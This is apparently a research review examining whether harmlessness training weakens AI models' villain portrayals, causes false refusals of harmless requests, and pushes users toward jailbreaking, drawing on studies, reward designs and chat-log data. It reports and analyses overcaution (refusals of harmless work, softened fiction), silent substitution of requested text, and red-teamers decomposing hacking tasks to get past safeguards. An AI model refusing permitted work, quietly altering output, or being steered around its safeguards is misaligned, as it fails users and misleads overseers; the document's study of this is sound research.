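The researchers conclude that models struggle with whatever contradicts their safety training, but their figures only partly fit this. The 23 villains described as loyal drew an average penalty of 3.74, higher than for any of those negative traits. Even loyal paragons (3.43) did worse than cruel villains. Two villains with almost the same traits can also get very different penalties. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty was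 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89. Something about the scene, or about the character's role in the plot, must matter a good deal.

The most telling evidence is a scene between two schemers, Queen Maeve and the paranoid King Erawan. In the novel, she tries to seduce him to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, turned this into a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back "in pieces". The judge deducted 16 points, including 5 because Maeve gave away the location of a key. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the two warily trade smiles and hints, and lost 8 points.

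Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes deceptive language more than aggression. That may be true, but Claude's version contained more open violence than the scene called for, which would be odd if the training worked as a filter on harmful content. Maeve's mistake with the key looks more like the habit of an assistant trained to be forthcoming. Scheming may also just be hard to write, since a schemer has to want one thing and say another for the whole scene, while a hero can say what he means.

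### The ranking of models

The researchers ranked 18 models by their villain scores and set the result beside Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between chatbots' answers. These are ten of them:

| Model | Villain rank | Villain score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1 | 2.96 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 2 | 2.82 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2.75 | 1 |
| o3 | 6 | 2.70 | 2 |
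| Hunyuan TurboS | 7 | 2.66 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 2.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning | 14 | 2.53 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 | 2.48 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17 | 2.41 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 2.33 | 10 |

General popularity predicts little here. Yi and colleagues also argue that "highly aligned" models are impaired most, citing the Claude family as their example. But they relied on reputation instead of measuring how strongly the models had been aligned, and the two lowest-ranked models aren't Claude models. The ranks also exaggerate small differences, since only 0.06 points separate tenth place from fifteenth.

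A model may rank low on villains because it is a weak actor in general, so it is fairer to compare its villains with its own paragons. The preprint gives the figures for seven models. Without reasoning, villains scored 0.75 below paragons for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.72 below for Grok 4 Fast, 0.71 below for Qwen3-Max and 0.64 below for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-4.5 had the smallest drop, at 0.46. Both Claude models scored lower on villains than on paragons, but their drops were not unusual.

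The more serious problem is that Yi and colleagues tested no base model or helpful-only model, so they can't separate the effect of harmlessness training from that of the rest of post-training or the difficulty of the roles. The judge is also a tuned model and might give villains lower scores regardless of how well they are played.

### The same model before and after preference training

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. The researchers wrote profiles of 211 characters, half moral and half immoral. Some were famous and others were invented for the study. Five open models played scenes in which three characters talk for 18 turns, and GPT-4o judged the results.

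Scenes with mostly immoral casts scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower, depending on the model. Fame and profile format made little consistent difference. People who rated a sample of scenes from two of the models also scored the moral casts higher, 3.19 to 2.69 out of 5 for one model and 3.63 to 3.39 for the other. Only one person rated each sample, but the result makes it unlikely that the gap comes only from how the judge scores scenes.

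Jun and colleagues compared three successive stages of post-training for one model, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters. "Fidelity" in this table means how faithfully the scene reflects the profiles. The overall score also counts how human the characters seem and how good the story is.

| Stage | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 19.70 | 15.37 |
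| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 25.42 | 17.79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.24 | 7.58 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

Preference training cut fidelity to immoral characters almost in half and left fidelity to moral ones about the same. This result compares the same model before and after training, so it is much better evidence than the ranking that post-training can make a model worse at playing villains. Overall scores rose at the same time, even for immoral casts, mainly because the stories improved.

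Preference training rewards many qualities at once, so harmlessness may not be what caused the decline. The timing also weakens the critics' explanation. In the related OLMo 3 models, unsafe answers had already become rare by the end of instruction tuning. If OLMo 3.1 developed in the same way, it had learned most of its harmlessness before it got worse at playing villains. A preference for pleasant text, like the one the crowdworkers showed for poems, would fit the timing better. This is only a guess, because nobody has trained this model on the same preferences without the safety examples.

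Part of the gap may also be unrelated to training. Overall scores for immoral casts were already 4.5 points lower after instruction tuning, and Jun and colleagues point out that conflict and manipulation may be harder to portray anyway.

They tried to rule out some of these differences by rewriting the profiles. Making moral characters immoral lowered the score of the largest Qwen3 model they tested by 22.2 points, while making immoral characters moral raised it by 3.5. The fall is more than twice the ordinary gap, so some of it probably comes from characters who no longer make sense, such as a famous hero with a murderer's ambitions. But changing only the character's goal still lowered the score by 12.1 points.

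The models also struggled mostly with characters' goals and moral beliefs. Their portrayal of surface traits such as extraversion held up fairly well as the researchers added immoral characters to a scene. For example, a model with this weakness would still play a loan shark as gruff, but the character would no longer seem motivated by money.

### A prosocial habit or a block on harmful content

Yi and colleagues found that models were not much worse at playing villains than egoists, and that cruelty was no harder to play than selfishness. The opposite results would be expected if the main problem were the one critics usually describe, that harmlessness training stops the model when a story gets too dark.

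A general habit of being considerate, open and fair fits the results better. It would interfere whenever a character had to put himself first, even if he hurt no one. It would also affect roles that involve no villainy. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this prediction in *RoleCDE*. They gave models ordinary roles and about 24,000 dilemmas in which the role's interests conflict with a moral consideration. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment.

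Twelve of the 17 models chose the role's interests less than half the time. GPT-4.1 did so 59% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 13% of the time. DeepSeek's rate fell from 51% in V3 to 23% in V3.2, so newer versions don't necessarily play roles more faithfully. Making the dilemmas harder changed little, which suggests a fixed leaning more than a judgment about each case.

These percentages aren't failure rates, though, because a model that picks the moral option may be playing the part reasonably. GPT-4o wrote the "role values" specifically to oppose the moral ones, but plenty of real compliance officers would report the problem, and many would say that doing so is their role. The study does show that models lean towards the decent choice even when the alternative is a mildly selfish decision at work that a safety filter wouldn't need to stop.

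This tendency is also easy to change. Lai and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on answers that put the role first, and both then prioritized the role more often in all eight role categories. Their scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness changed by less than 3.5 points.

Harmlessness training could produce this habit, since examples of declining to hurt people are also examples of being considerate. But helpfulness training could also produce it, since it rewards a model for sharing information and putting the user first. After enough helpfulness training, a model may be unable to identify what a selfish person would do next, much as the models trained on one side of a value disagreement stopped identifying the other side's answers. The natural test would be a helpful-only model, which none of these studies included. If it played egoists as badly as the finished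 assistant does, the critics would be wrong to blame harmlessness training.

### Faithful villains and safe content

Developers have a reason to be wary of models that play villains well. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is hard for a model to portray a villain faithfully while keeping its content safe. A model playing the Joker might stay in character by explaining how to build a bomb, but the instructions would be just as dangerous outside the story.

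Their first piece of evidence is weak. They compared nine models by converting each one's safety and role-play scores into two shares that add up to one, so one share has to fall when the other rises, whatever the models are like.

Their training experiment is better. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 25,000 lines of role-play dialogue, keeping the total fixed while raising the villains' share from nothing to half. As the share rose, the model became better at reproducing characters' knowledge, style and hostile social behaviour, but did worse on multiple-choice questions about offensive language and bias. Those questions test whether a model can recognize a problem, not whether its villains say anything dangerous. Still, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Beware of Your Po!* that fine-tuning for role-play may weaken safety, particularly with villains.

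The experiment suggests that practice improves role-play, so some of the weakness that Yi and colleagues measured may come from a shortage of villains in post-training data. Concern about harm could indirectly cause that shortage. A developer who leaves out villains' dialogue for safety's sake gets a model that plays villains poorly, even if training never penalizes a fictional threat.

Tang and colleagues then tried to get both faithful and safe villains:

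1. Two reward models score each training dialogue, one for portrayal and one for safety.
2. The role-playing model learns to write down both scores before it replies. It therefore decides, for each combination of character and question, how far to lean towards one or the other.
3. In an optional extra round, the model writes 20 replies to each of 4,886 prompts closely tied to villains' stories. It gives safety more weight where the question is likely to draw something harmful out of the character. The researchers keep only sufficiently safe replies and train on them.

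| Model | Training | Portrayal | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.550 |
| | Scores before replies | 0.618 | 0.594 |
| | With the extra round | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| | Scores before replies | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| | With the extra round | 0.644 | 0.722 |

Writing the scores first improved both safety and portrayal in both models, so ordinary fine-tuning hadn't reached a hard limit. The extra round of training made Mistral safer again, but its portrayal worsened by more than it had improved. In a small trial with five villains, three graduate students found the fully trained Llama model safer than the models it was compared with and about as good at playing the villains.

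One of Tang and colleagues' own examples is less reassuring. Asked whether he feels remorse, their Joker replies that he understands why people would, and that he never targets "innocent lives for fun". The question was harmless, and a remorseless answer would have been too, but the researchers present the reply as the model adjusting well to a harmful topic. A writer who had asked for the Joker would have got a softened character, as did the novelist whose loan shark suggests a payment plan.

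## Refusals of harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is a plainer failure to follow instructions than playing a villain badly, which is at least an attempt at the task. The link to harmlessness training is also clearer, because developers train models to refuse some requests. If the novelist asks for the loan shark's speech and the model replies "I can't help with that", a tendency to write pleasant prose is unlikely to be the cause.

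### Why false refusals happen

A model has only the wording of a request as evidence of what the user will do with the answer, so in training it learns which words and topics tend to go with refusals. This is how Bianchi and colleagues' models came to respond warily to a question about where to shoot a photo, and Anthropic's 2022 assistants came to give evasive answers about anything sensitive.

In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse unsafe requests, two requests for the same technical figures for setting off a firework igniter from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. Since both requests asked for the same information, o3 either supplied dangerous figures or refused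 a harmless request.

Even a model that interprets wording well has to decide how dangerous a request must seem before it refuses. Suppose it gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The invented figures below describe 10,000 requests on sensitive topics, of which 100 are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Share of refusals that are false |
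|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 98 | 495 | 83% |
| Middle threshold | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| High threshold | 72 | 10 | 12% |
| Low threshold, better scoring | 98 | 50 | 34% |

In the first three rows, the developer only trades one kind of mistake for the other. In the last row, the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and false refusals fall by 90% with no loss of safety. The low threshold refuses just 5% of harmless requests, but these requests are so much more common than harmful ones that five out of six refusals go to people who meant no harm.

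A low threshold for refusing may still be right for some topics. One detailed answer about a pathogen could do more damage than thousands of unnecessary refusals, but a threatening speech in a novel is very unlikely to. A model that applies the same caution to both will be too strict about the novel or too lax about the pathogen.

### Tests that sound dangerous

The first tests of false refusal used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes XSTest as the first test suite for false refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, all written by hand, and 200 unsafe prompts, which are needed because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench followed with about 80,000 "seemingly toxic" prompts in ten categories, generated with language models.

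Researchers still use both tests, but neither measures how often ordinary users get false refusals, because the prompts are designed to provoke them. Llama 2, for example, falsely refused far more alarming-sounding prompts than ordinary ones.

### The persona, the task and the wording

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues looked for false refusals in routine work instead. They gave 16 open models three classification tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Each prompt asked the model to answer as a person from one of 15 groups would, such as a Muslim person or a man, and used one of nine wordings. For each text, the researchers drew ten combinations of group and wording at random, which made 127,010 prompts per model.

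The models refused 1.4% of the time on the logic task, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness. The averages hide enormous differences between models. These are the percentages for six of them:

| Model | Logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56 | 35.69 | 87.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 1.59 | 23.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
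| Gemma 7B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 7.71 | 13.18 |

Meta's models improved with each generation, while Google's Gemma got worse. The model mattered more than the task, the persona or the wording, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over false refusals. A score near zero doesn't prove good judgment, though, because the study included no harmful requests and a model that never refuses anything would score just as well.

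Personas had a smaller effect, which shrank in newer models. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the persona was a Black person, 12.3% for a White person, 8.3% for a Muslim person and 4.3% for a man. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 14 percentage points more often with a persona than without one. Naming a race doesn't make it harmful to rate a text, so the models again seem to be reacting to surface signs. Some of the refusals are defensible, however, because guessing how "a Black person" would react to a text invites stereotyping.

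Models also refused more when the prompt left the form of the answer open. A third of the prompt wordings left it open, a third required only the label, and a third also required the model to pick one of the options. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the open prompts but averaged 13.2% across all three forms, so practically all of its refusals came from the open prompts. The same was true of Qwen1.5 32B, which refused 52.0% of the open prompts and averaged 17.3% across the three forms. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank wording as the least important factor overall, but their ranking covers many models that hardly ever refuse. For a user of Gemma 2 9B, adding "only answer with the label" would have prevented most of these refusals.

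The researchers could have overcounted refusals on open prompts. Their program identified refusals by typical opening phrases, including "No,". Some prompts were questions beginning "Would a…", and a proper answer to these can start with "No,". But the logic task used questions of this kind and produced very few refusals, so the error is probably small.

A speech for a novel is even more open-ended than a rating with an explanation, but nobody has shown that the effect extends to fiction. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and many were old when the study appeared in September 2025. Llama 2, which refused the most, dates from 2023. The study is therefore better evidence about what triggers false refusals than about how common they are now.

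### Rewarding safe answers

Yuan and colleagues' remedy for o3's inconsistency is to judge the answer instead of the request. They call the method safe completion, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5:

1. OpenAI writes a policy for each sensitive category, stating which answers are unsafe. For crime, the main test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars passes, and working instructions don't.
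2. A model reads the policy along with a request, reasons about both and responds in one of three ways. It can answer fully, give a general answer without the dangerous detail, or refuse with a reason and some alternatives. A second model removes unsafe answers, and the researchers train on the rest without showing the policy.
3. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is r = h × s.

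The multiplication matters most for dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. With invented scores, three answers to the question about the igniter might compare as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation without the figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

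Earlier training rewarded the model for refusing or complying correctly, so a general explanation had no particular value. Under the new reward, a general explanation scores higher than either a refusal or a full answer. But if the request is plainly harmless, a full answer scores close to 1, so the model gains nothing by withholding detail.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini. Both received the same amount of safety training, and they differed only in whether that training taught refusals or safe completions. This is a rare matched experiment from a leading developer, but it compares two kinds of harmlessness training and includes no version without any.

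On about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Another model rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The average rating rose by more than a point on malicious requests, but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, some of them harmless, the average rating rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

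Human reviewers agreed with the general direction. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. It shows that the kind of harmlessness training affects how helpful a model is, even when the amount stays the same. The gain was largest on malicious requests, where users got an explanation and a safe alternative instead of a flat refusal. The gain on harmless requests was small, but it is more relevant to the critics' argument.

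### Fewer refusals or less visible ones

Partial help can be of little use to someone who wanted the whole request carried out. On OpenAI's helpfulness scale, an answer earns a 3 either for carrying out part of the request or for offering a good alternative, so half of a requested speech could get the same score as a different speech.

The reward formula could even favour a softened villain. Suppose the safety model wrongly gives a menacing version of the loan shark's speech a score of 0.5. Even with perfect helpfulness, that version earns a reward of 0.5, while a milder one that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6. A refusal would score worse than either. Training would then replace a false refusal with a weaker speech, and the novelist might not notice that it had been softened. OpenAI hasn't reported this happening in fiction, but its helpfulness ratings wouldn't necessarily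 reveal it.

An answer that states what it leaves out is easier to steer than a flat refusal, because the user can see what is missing and decide what to ask for next. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the engineering version of the igniter request, it first stated that it wouldn't supply the figures or calculate how often the igniter would fail. It then offered a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit model with no numbers filled in.

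Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found that models don't always refuse openly. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked several models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. The task is simple, the text is public, and any departure from it is easy to detect. Sometimes models replaced the passage with a "neutral" summary, or said they would repeat everything and then stopped partway. DeepSeek's chatbot replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an inalienable part of China.

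Dai and colleagues call such responses deceptive, a word that fits DeepSeek's substitution better than an answer that breaks off and asks whether to continue. But they are right that counts of refusals miss these cases, and their own main count left them out. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. A drop would be expected after OpenAI's change of method, but nearly all of this one came from refusals that cited the length of the text, which made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those, both models refused a little over 1% of the pages.

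Length may not always have been the real reason for a refusal. GPT-4.1 cited length when it refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, although it repeated more than 380 longer pages. If length was the real reason, many of these refusals had nothing to do with harm. Either way, the fall from 3.9% to 1.2% is weak evidence that safe completion made GPT-5 more likely to handle sensitive text.

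The study also found that refusal rates can change quickly without an announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the ten pages about abortion to refusing two. Texas was passing a law on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection.

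Small changes like this need repeated tests. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" 100 more times, it refused explicitly 88 times and failed less obviously to repeat the text the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had previously repeated without trouble, 75 times out of 100. It never refused "Skilled worker". A request close to the threshold can get a different response each time, so a user can't tell from one refusal whether the model would always refuse that request.

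Silent departures seem less common when the request is openly harmful. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,200 answers from 16 models by what each answer did, regardless of what it claimed to do. The models failed to carry out 77% of the harmful requests. Nine-tenths of those responses contained an explicit refusal, and 39% went on to provide something else of substance. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly aims to keep the refusal and add an explanation and alternatives. Neither study covers harmless requests that a model suspects are harmful.

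Developers sometimes hide a restriction from users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that users wouldn't find out. This restriction was deliberate and applied to one kind of work, but it shows that a company can make a model's answers worse without making it refuse, so a count of refusals would miss the change.

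### Refusal rates in 2026

Developers now report very low rates of explicit false refusals. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's figures, says that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of any recent model.

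The trade-off persists. In tests of security-related coding, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

These tests omit much of what a user experiences. In the tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, testers send single messages that are clearly harmless but touch on a sensitive topic, and the model runs without the finished product's extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 rarely refused under these conditions. In actual use, classifiers (small models that detect risky requests) can block a request that the model would have answered.

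*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at launch, Fable 5's classifiers stopped almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable Claude model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the outside tester Artificial Analysis saw this fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and another outside tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

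*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* defends the strict launch, arguing that if Anthropic had waited for better classifiers, users would have had the older model all of the time instead of perhaps 5% of the time. This is a fair argument for users with general questions, but a weaker one for biologists, who probably get the older model more often.

Dai and colleagues also tested OpenAI's separate moderation system, which flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia pages, usually for violence. The flagged pages included many descriptions of television police dramas and a biographical passage about a fatal car accident. A filter like this could block a crime novelist's request without the model being involved.

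Anthropic's two 2026 products make the cause of a refusal easier to identify. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved users. If Mythos answers a question about a virus and Fable blocks it, harmlessness training can't explain the block. As part of its assessment of serious risks, Anthropic also keeps a helpful-only version of the model and lets some outside testers use versions with and without harmlessness training. Comparing versions with and without the training on harmless requests would show how many false refusals it causes.

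Ordinary traffic would give a more realistic refusal rate than prompts written for a test. Anthropic took a step in this direction by sampling cybersecurity-related sessions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and having a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

Even this sample would miss people who had stopped bringing such work to Claude. In a sample of all traffic, the average refusal rate would be tiny even if people in a few professions were refused every day, because most people ask about nothing sensitive.

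### Professional work and verified access

Some harmless security work remains blocked. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for weaknesses in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. It uses file type as a sign of intent, much as a trained model uses wording, but Anthropic chose this sign openly.

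Judging each answer separately has limits too. Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. Its testers split hacking tasks into requests that were each defensive or educational. In four sessions they ended up with a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts. Anthropic allows such requests because blocking them would also block people repairing software.

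In medicine, the August change was meant to allow everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Research is harder to separate from misuse. Constantin's example is a live vaccine, which requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The closest measurement for legal and medical advice comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, who found that models failed to carry out 47% of requests for specialized advice, compared with 95% of requests about violent crime. An automatic classifier had labelled all of these requests unsafe, so the 47% isn't a false refusal rate, but it suggests that models' responses match the classifier's labels less often for professional advice.

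Verified access addresses the weakness of using a single threshold for everyone. The company checks who the user is, rather than guessing intent from the wording of a request, and applies looser limits to people it has approved. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted life scientists this way and in September planned to do the same for security specialists. If harmful requests are much rarer among approved users than among the public, a high threshold for refusal lets few harmful requests through and prevents most false refusals.

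The method depends on the user having a credential to check. A laboratory can show what it does more easily than a student, a hobbyist or an independent researcher. The looser limits also cover only biology and security, so they don't help a novelist whose request is refused because the villain sounds too threatening.

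## What people do when a chatbot refuses

The critics' third claim is that ordinary users turn to adversarial prompting when a model won't do what they ask. The best survey evidence comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a survey of 3,270 UK adults conducted in June and July 2024. The sample roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and just over a third used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. After excluding people who rushed, failed an attention check or turned out not to use chatbots, the researchers had 906 regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

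### Two-thirds of those who met a refusal

Grosse and Ebert asked people whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Of the 834 who answered, 483 (57.9%) said it had never happened, 186 said it had happened once, and 165 said it had happened more than once. Grosse and Ebert then asked only the 351 people who had met a refusal whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot output something it had at first refused. Of these, 231 said they had, 114 of them once and 117 more than once.

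The researchers describe 28% of their sample as having jailbroken a chatbot. That figure depends heavily on how many people had met a refusal. Of the 351 who had, 231 (66%) tried to get round it. The paper doesn't account for 13 of the 351, and leaving them out raises the share to 68%.

Two-thirds sounds like strong support for the critics, but Grosse and Ebert use "jailbreaking" for any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. They avoided the word in their questions because people may do this without thinking of it as jailbreaking. As a result, their count includes several kinds of behaviour. If a chatbot refused to write the loan shark's speech, the novelist could respond in at least five ways:

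| Response | What the novelist does | Counts as jailbreaking in the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Explains the scene better, or asks for something slightly different | Yes |
| Resending | Sends the same request again | Yes |
| Adversarial prompting | Uses wording meant to override the model's restrictions | Yes |
| Switching model | Takes the request to another company's chatbot | Probably not |
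| Giving up | Writes the speech by hand, or cuts the scene | No |

Only adversarial prompting supports the critics' claim, and the survey can't separate it from rephrasing and resending.

Of the 231 people who had tried, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities or limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. They could choose more than one motive. The people who wanted information come closest to the critics' account. They make up about a third of those who had met a refusal and 14% of everyone who answered. But Grosse and Ebert didn't ask what the information was, so we don't know how many of these requests were harmless.

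Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and mentioned a gory scene. The other knew that the request was fine and the chatbot had misread it. Critics have users like these in mind. Others like them may have ticked the box for information, but only these two are clearly identifiable from the survey.

The survey also has no comparison group, because the researchers asked the question only of people who had been refused. Someone whose first prompt was adversarial and worked might never have been refused, and so would not be counted. Adversarial prompting could also lead to refusals, rather than result from them. A person who enjoys testing a chatbot's limits will get more refusals than one who asks it for recipes, so some of the 231 probably got refusals because they were looking for them.

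### Story prompts in chat logs

Chat logs record what people typed instead of what they remember. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Deshmukh and colleagues used a language model to pick out 275,635 English prompts that asked for a story.

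An automatic classifier found that the models refused about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others. "Explicit" here covers sexual and fetish content and crude humour about the body. Since 43.5% of the story prompts were explicit, roughly nine in ten refusals must have been of explicit prompts. The loan shark's speech would count as non-explicit. Refusals of non-explicit prompts were rare, but 1.9% isn't a false refusal rate, because some of those prompts may also have asked for something harmful. It also doesn't include speeches that a model wrote but softened.

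To see what people did next, Deshmukh and colleagues linked prompts that were versions of the same request:

1. They compared the openings of prompts, up to 300 tokens, and grouped those that shared at least half of their three-word sequences.
2. Within each group, they put the prompts in order of time and linked each one to the earlier prompt it most resembled.
3. This gave 24,291 "edit trees", which branch wherever a user went back to an older version and changed it differently. Half of the trees contain three prompts or fewer.

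When people revised a prompt, the earlier version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. People apparently prefer to open a new chat and paste in an edited request, so a researcher who looked at one conversation at a time would miss most of what users do after an unsatisfactory reply.

Of the sensitive prompts that users sent after a refusal, 17% were the same text sent again within two hours. After other replies, 8% were, presumably because people also resend a prompt to get another version of a story they liked. The researchers compared each user's behaviour after refusals with that user's behaviour after other replies, so the gap isn't simply due to some people being more persistent than others. Refusals therefore seem to have roughly doubled the rate of resending.

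Resending a prompt unchanged isn't adversarial prompting, and it can be quite reasonable, because about 36% of these resends got an answer for the average user. Many of these refusals were partly a matter of chance, like GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat certain Wikipedia pages. To evaluate the third claim, we would need to know how many of the remaining prompts after a refusal contained ordinary changes and how many contained adversarial ones, but the paper doesn't report this.

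### Jailbreaks in the opening prompt

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people who jailbreak usually start that way rather than turning to it after a refusal. The most direct evidence on timing comes from trees in which at least one prompt contained a jailbreak instruction. In 83.1% of them, the opening prompt contained one. If these instructions appeared at random points, the figure would be 50% in a tree of two prompts and lower in larger trees.

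This counts against the simplest version of the critics' account, in which a writer turns to adversarial wording only after meeting a refusal partway through a story. But a user who met several refusals in March might begin every story in April with an instruction meant to prevent them. Each new story starts a new tree, so a tree doesn't include refusals from the user's earlier stories. Other users may have learned such wording from other people without ever being refused. The researchers found near-identical prompts at many different internet addresses. They think the most likely explanation is one person using several networks, but some prompts may have spread through forums or chat groups.

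The way the trees were built could also hide some reactions to refusals. Suppose a model refuses a 60-word request, and the user sends it again with 100 words of new instructions in front. The new prompt contains 158 three-word sequences, and 58 of them also appear in the original. That overlap of 37% is below the 50% cut-off. Unless other prompts connected the two, the method would treat the longer prompt as the start of a new tree, with the jailbreak in its opening prompt, even though the user wrote it in response to a refusal. Any addition longer than the original request would have this effect. Nobody has checked how often this happened, so 83.1% may be too high.

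In the same logs, people kept rewriting explicit stories even without refusals, mainly because they were interested in the stories. Deshmukh and colleagues compared trees by the same users and found that those with explicit content were 1.78 times as large as those without. The ratio was still 1.54 among trees in which the models refused nothing.

WildChat's users aren't typical. The service was free and masked their IP addresses, which may have attracted people who wanted to try prompts that the usual services disallow. A few users were also far more active than the rest. In the edit data, the typical user contributed one tree and the most active contributed 5,560.

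### Leaving the conversation

People can also simply stop. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, to estimate how often a refusal makes them do so. The method relies on the randomness in models' replies, since the same model may refuse one user and answer another who sent almost the same prompt. If chance decided which user was refused, the refusal probably caused any difference in what the two do next.

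1. Kireyev kept conversations in which OpenAI's moderation system gave the opening message at least a slight risk score, since that is where refusals occur.
2. A language model judged whether the chatbot's first reply was a refusal.
3. Kireyev compared conversations with closely similar openings and recorded whether the user sent another message. The main estimate also uses statistical models to adjust for the remaining differences in content and risk.

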